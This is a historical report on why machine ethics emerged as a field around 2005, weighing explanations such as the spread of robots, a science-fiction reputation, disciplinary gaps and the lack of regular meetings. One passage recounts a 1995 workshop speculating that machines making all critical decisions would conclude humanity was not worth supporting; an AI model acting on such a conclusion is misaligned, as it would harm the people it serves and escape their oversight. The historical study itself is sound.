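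Intensity runs from −2 for great displeasure to 2 for great pleasure, and duration can be in days. As an illustration, suppose a care robot must decide what to do when a patient refuses a pill, and only the patient is affected. If accepting the refusal carries a 10% chance of ten days' serious illness, it scores −2 × 10 × 0.1 = −2. If calling the nurse is 90% likely to annoy the patient for a day, it scores −1 × 1 × 0.9 = −0.9, so the program would call the nurse. If the chance of illness were only 4%, accepting would score −0.8 and the program would accept the refusal. This calculation is Gips's 1991 weighted sum with equal weights, except that his formula did not include probability.

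Three of the contributors had worked on the subject for longer. Moor wrote on the nature and importance of machine ethics, McLaren on his two earlier programs, and Allen, with Wallach and Smit, on top-down and bottom-up approaches. Gips, Danielson, Clarke and Hall are not among the known contributors. Most of the people who formed the field were therefore newcomers, and the earlier authors did not bring it together.

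### Too few machines to worry about

The simplest explanation is that before 2000 there were few machines whose ethics anybody needed to worry about. Allen and colleagues gave a similar reason for starting when they did. Industrial robots had already injured and killed people, but they worked in closed areas among trained staff. By 2006 robots were vacuuming homes, making deliveries in hospitals and guiding museum visitors, and companies were developing robots to help housebound elderly people. In *Roboethics* (2006), Veruggio and Operto likewise began their case with industry figures showing double-digit growth in many branches of robotics.

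The founders gave this reason at the time, so they did not invent it years later to explain their own success. It also accounts for why roboethics and machine ethics began within about three years of each other, even though they had different founders, who worked in different countries and professions. A change that affected everyone, such as the spread of robots, explains this timing better than the energy of any one organizer.

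However, people had long been using machines that raised the same questions. *Why Machine Ethics?* opens with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, and asks what a driverless train should do. London Underground first tested driverless trains in April 1964, and the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced trolley cases in 1967, so someone could have asked the same question almost forty years earlier.

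The early programs did not need a robot either. To compare five actions that each affect ten people, the Andersons' utilitarian program multiplies three numbers for each person under each action, a total of 100 multiplications. A home computer of the early 1980s could have done that in seconds. When the Andersons started, there were no self-driving cars on the roads. The first driverless vehicles to complete the US military's 132-mile desert race did so in October 2005, a month before the symposium.

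The shortage of robots therefore explains why few people felt a need for machine ethics better than it explains why nobody could work on it. Michael Anderson's account supports this reading, since he blames a "myopic view" of which behaviour raises ethical concerns and of how quickly autonomous systems would arrive. On his account, some of the relevant machines already existed, but people did not recognize their relevance.

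### A reputation for science fiction

Michael Anderson recalls that at the turn of the century most people thought machine ethics belonged to science fiction and would stay there for the foreseeable future. The Andersons responded by limiting their research to immediate, practical concerns, hoping to persuade at least some people that it was needed. Allen also met people who assumed he was talking about human-level AI and dismissed the topic as "pure science fiction". Others thought he was asking whether robots deserve rights.

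These recollections date from 2021 and 2010, and founders of a field have some reason to remember more resistance than there was. But the 2006 article shows that the worry was real at the time. In a section headed with the question of whether the subject is science fiction or a scientific challenge, Allen and colleagues insist that they are not futurists.

AI researchers had contributed to this reputation themselves. In *Just Another Artifact* (1998), Bryson and Kime describe a 1995 workshop at Tufts University, chaired by Daniel Dennett and attended by several leading AI researchers. The participants discussed a future in which machines made all the critical decisions and would inevitably conclude that humanity was not worth supporting. When the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that this might not happen, somebody called him "conservative". In those years, a researcher who wanted to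 discuss practical matters such as pill reminders would have had trouble distinguishing that work from this kind of speculation.

The organizers of the 2005 symposium rejected a paper by Bill Hibbard on super-intelligent machines, though they offered him a poster. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard blames poor reviewing and says that they also rejected a paper by a well-known writer on AI ethics. Both papers dealt with practical problems that intelligent machines could cause, such as nearly everyone losing their job. The reviewers may have thought the papers weak, but one would also expect organizers who were trying to keep the subject respectable to reject such papers.

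Hibbard also complained that apart from Guarini's neural network, every paper about implementation relied on logic, and that nobody considered reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. The approaches varied more than Hibbard claimed, since the Andersons' program did arithmetic and McLaren's compared cases. Hibbard's point about rewards was good, though, and researchers such as Tennant and colleagues later built agents that learned from them.

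The science-fiction explanation does not easily account for the early publications. *AI Magazine* printed LaChat's article on machines as persons, and MIT Press printed Gips's speculations about robot saints. The "Prolegomena" began with an invitation from an AI journal. Editors were evidently willing to publish this work. The topic's science-fiction reputation may still have discouraged readers from devoting their careers to it, which would be consistent with the record of occasional papers and little follow-up.

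There is little sign that researchers stayed away because they thought ethics could not be computed. The Andersons set out to show that it could be, so they must have expected the objection. But when Allen, Varner and Zinser argued in 2000 that Bentham's and Kant's theories might be impossible to compute, other researchers responded by looking for different approaches.

### An objection from within AI

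Some AI researchers had a principled reason to resist the subject. Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime, then at the University of Edinburgh, argued that an AI system is an artifact like a factory, a weapon or a political system, and that it is dangerous when the people who control it are careless or malevolent. They thought worrying about the machine's own motives distracts attention from those people.

Their argument starts from the view that ethics holds a society together. They argue that it has to work mostly through people's inner sense of obligation, because a society that relied on outside punishment would need a good percentage of its population as police. This sense of obligation depends on identification, so people feel most obliged to themselves and their families, then to neighbours and others in whom they see something of themselves.

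Bryson and Kime thought that a machine that is good at language, mathematics and reason seems more human than it is, because people like to distinguish themselves from animals by these abilities. People may then mistake the machine for a member of society with ambitions of its own, or give its interests too much weight when they conflict with a person's.

They replied that one human-like ability does not bring the others with it. IBM's chess computer could beat almost anybody, but its program contained nothing about power or human society. In the 1980s a self-copying program known as the internet worm disabled computers around the world. It had no intent to cause damage, but a programming mistake made it copy itself repeatedly on the same machine.

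Bryson and Kime did not discuss programming a care robot to weigh a refusal against a risk of harm, and their argument did not oppose it. They even wanted to use AI to teach ethics, by having schoolchildren build software "portraits" of themselves and their friends and so learn how a person differs from a program that imitates one. But someone persuaded by their argument would have good reason to work on computer ethics instead of machine ethics. The safeguards they proposed were mostly of that kind, such as regular audits by people, though they also suggested having programs of a different design monitor the system.

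The two sides' credit card examples show how close they were. Bryson and Kime praised the software that looks for stolen cards because it only flagged unusual purchases, and an employee then phoned the customer to check. Allen and colleagues used the same kind of software as an example of why machines need ethics, because it had blocked Allen's card before anyone phoned him. Both descriptions may be accurate. If so, within eight years at least one company had let the software act without the prior human check that Bryson and Kime's reassurance depended on.

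The article shows that a researcher could take the ethics of AI seriously and still think the machine was the wrong thing to focus on, though a single article cannot show how many AI researchers agreed with it.

### Two professions and an older subject

In 2010 an interviewer asked Allen why so little work existed on giving machines ethical sensitivity when the need seemed obvious. Allen attributed the gap to the newness of the field rather than to deliberate neglect. He added that engineers tend to prefer well-defined problems while philosophers like controversial ones, which makes it hard to bring the two together.

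Allen was describing what people in each profession prefer. It is plausible that universities also reward them for working on different problems, because a philosopher earns little credit for a working program that applies an uncontroversial principle, and an engineer earns little for a clear account of a problem nobody can solve. But this is an inference from Allen's remark, and a survey of hiring and promotion would be better evidence.

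The gap between the professions was real, but it remained after the field formed. In a Carnegie Council podcast, Allen and Wallach discussed Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that gave moral verdicts on situations people typed in. It labeled mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, but could label genocide as acceptable if the user added that it would save some number of people. Delphi's makers had dismissed the top-down approach because, they said, philosophers had made no progress with it for centuries. Wallach asked several well-known colleagues in machine ethics whether the makers had consulted them, and none had been consulted.

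Allen blamed both philosophers and computer scientists for the gap between them. He thought philosophers hedge their statements and concentrate on borderline cases that separate one theory from another, so they cannot tell an engineer which theory to use. He thought computer scientists have changed the world so much that they are inclined to think old problems need only new technology. Allen made these criticisms more than fifteen years after the first symposium. If the gap did not stop people from maintaining a field, it probably wasn't what stopped them from starting one.

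Some people had combined computing with philosophy or psychology much earlier. Danielson was a philosopher who programmed in Prolog, and Adams-Webber and Ford were a psychologist and a computer scientist. The Andersons are married, so their collaboration did not depend on a conference or a grant.

The people who might have been interested may also have already been working in computer ethics. Müller explains in *The History of Digital Ethics* that the first discussions of ethics and computers concerned the conduct of those who worked with them. The American electrical engineers' institute had adopted principles of professional conduct before there were electronic computers, and the main American computing society adopted its own guidelines fairly early in the profession's history. Anyone who asked about ethics and computers in the 1970s or 1980s could therefore find an existing answer about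 how people should behave.

Allen and colleagues and Anderson and Anderson both introduced machine ethics by contrasting it with the older subject of computer ethics. They used the contrast to show what work was missing, and did not say that computer ethics had kept anyone from doing it. Computer ethics may even have helped, since Moor was already a leading figure in it when he turned to ethical machines, and he brought his reputation with him.

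### Money and names

Around 1990, AI researchers lost much of their funding and confidence. The market for expert systems had disappointed investors, and governments and companies cut back. This slump may explain why no field of machine ethics formed, since people short of money tend to drop speculative projects.

The dates of the early works do not fit the idea that a slump in AI funding kept a field from forming. Of the 16 main works listed at the start of this report, seven appeared between 1991 and 1995, at or soon after the slump's low point. Only three appeared between 1982 and 1987, when AI was booming, and none from 1996 to 1999, when the internet boom had brought money back to computing. None of the participants quoted above mentions the slump. More money might have let Gips, or Adams-Webber and Ford, continue their work, but nothing shows that they stopped for lack of it.

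The variety of names is a slightly more promising explanation. Before 2000, someone looking for related work would have had to think of "ethical robots", "ethical machines", "artificial morality" and "ethical cognition". "Machine ethics" had been in print since 1987, but hardly anybody knew the term.

But the names multiplied as the field formed, so a shared name was not necessary. In 2006 Allen and colleagues gave "machine morality", "artificial morality" and "computational ethics" as alternatives to "machine ethics", and Veruggio had just added "roboethics". Search engines may have made the variety less of a problem, because a researcher who found one paper online could follow it to others. Veruggio's check on Google is a small sign that researchers had begun to search this way, but nobody has shown that it made a difference.

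### Organizing a movement

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat the people behind a new field as something like a social movement. The members share a fairly coherent programme for changing what scholars think or study, the programme is contentious in its setting, and they act together to advance it. Some of these movements offer a new theory or method, while others, as machine ethics did, draw attention to a neglected topic.

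In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), Frickel argues that new ideas are necessary, but that the ones that succeed are those whose supporters build networks and alliances. He rejects the common belief that science follows the best new ideas. The early history of machine ethics fits his view well. Gips's weighted sum and the Andersons' utilitarian program contain nearly the same idea, but the Andersons also organized a symposium.

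Frickel and Gross propose four conditions that make a movement more likely to emerge or succeed. The table applies them to the two periods.

| Condition | 1987 to 2000 | 2002 to 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| High-status people are dissatisfied with the main trends | Some interest, such as the AI researcher's list that prompted Allen's article | Moor took part, but the main organizers were not famous |
| The movement has access to funding, jobs or prestige | No grant for the subject is known | The National Science Foundation supported the Andersons, at the latest by the time they wrote up the symposium |
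| Members have places to meet possible recruits repeatedly | One workshop in Florida in 1991 with three papers on the subject | Workshops in Baden-Baden from 2002, then Sanremo and Arlington |
| Members present their ideas in ways that matter to people in existing fields | Weld and Etzioni did, with software that deletes files; Gips and Danielson mostly did not | Allen, the Andersons and Veruggio all stressed machines in use or soon to come |

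The clearest change between the periods is in meetings. Funding changed a little, but the grant may have come after the Andersons had started. The status of the people involved hardly changed.

Repeated meetings mattered because someone who became interested one year could come back the next with a paper, as was possible at Baden-Baden. The 1991 workshop brought Gips, Khan, and Adams-Webber and Ford together, but there was no later meeting on the subject.

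In 1994, Weld and Etzioni presented the problem in terms that any AI researcher could understand. They offered an algorithm and subtitled their paper "a call to arms," but no series of meetings followed. Another group did hold a meeting in the 1990s, but it had little practical appeal. No single group combined meetings with practical appeal until after 2002.

The importance of meetings is easy to overstate. People who know that a field formed in 2005 will look for earlier meetings and find them, but they will not look as hard for workshops that led nowhere. Meetings are also part of what makes a field, so explaining the lack of a field by the lack of meetings is partly circular. The explanation is informative only because regular workshops began in 2002, before the 2004 paper and the symposium. Muehlhauser also points out that Frickel and Gross offered their conditions as a starting point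 based on the cases they had seen, not as the result of a comprehensive study.

### How the explanations compare

The next table ranks the explanations from best to worst supported. It separates the participants' own explanations from those inferred from the dates or suggested by later writers, because first-hand accounts and patterns noticed afterwards are different kinds of evidence.

| Explanation | What participants said | What others inferred, or the dates suggest | Support |
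|---|---|---|---|
| No regular meetings | Nobody is known to have named this as the obstacle | Workshops began shortly before the field did | Strong, but partly circular |
| Few autonomous machines | The founders gave new robots as a reason to start | Roboethics and machine ethics began at almost the same time | Fairly strong |
| Seen as science fiction | Allen and Michael Anderson both recall it | Editors published early work anyway | Moderate |
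| Computer ethics was about people | The founders defined their field by contrast with it | It may have absorbed interested people, or supplied them | Uncertain |
| Two professions with different interests | Allen said it made collaboration hard | The gap was still there long after 2005 | Weak |
| Ethics cannot be computed | The Andersons set out to refute it | The doubt produced research | Weak |
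| Too many names | Allen and colleagues listed several, without complaint | The number grew as the field formed | Weak |
| Loss of funding around 1990 | Nobody is known to have mentioned it | Early work was most frequent just afterwards | Very weak |

The top three factors probably worked together, with no single one as the cause. As robots moved into homes and hospitals, the subject sounded less like fiction, which made it easier to find enough participants for a workshop.

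A single case cannot settle this, because robots, search engines, meetings and willing organizers all arrived within a few years of each other. Frickel warns that case studies do not yield general conclusions, and wants researchers to compare many movements. The study of AI rights offers one rough comparison. It had the same robots in the news, an even stronger association with science fiction, and an equally scattered literature. Harris found that academic interest in it grew substantially only more recently, and in 2022 still recommended creating specialized journals and conferences. That is some evidence that robots alone were not enough to start a field. But AI rights may also have developed more slowly because people find it harder to believe that a robot can be wronged than that it can hurt a patient.
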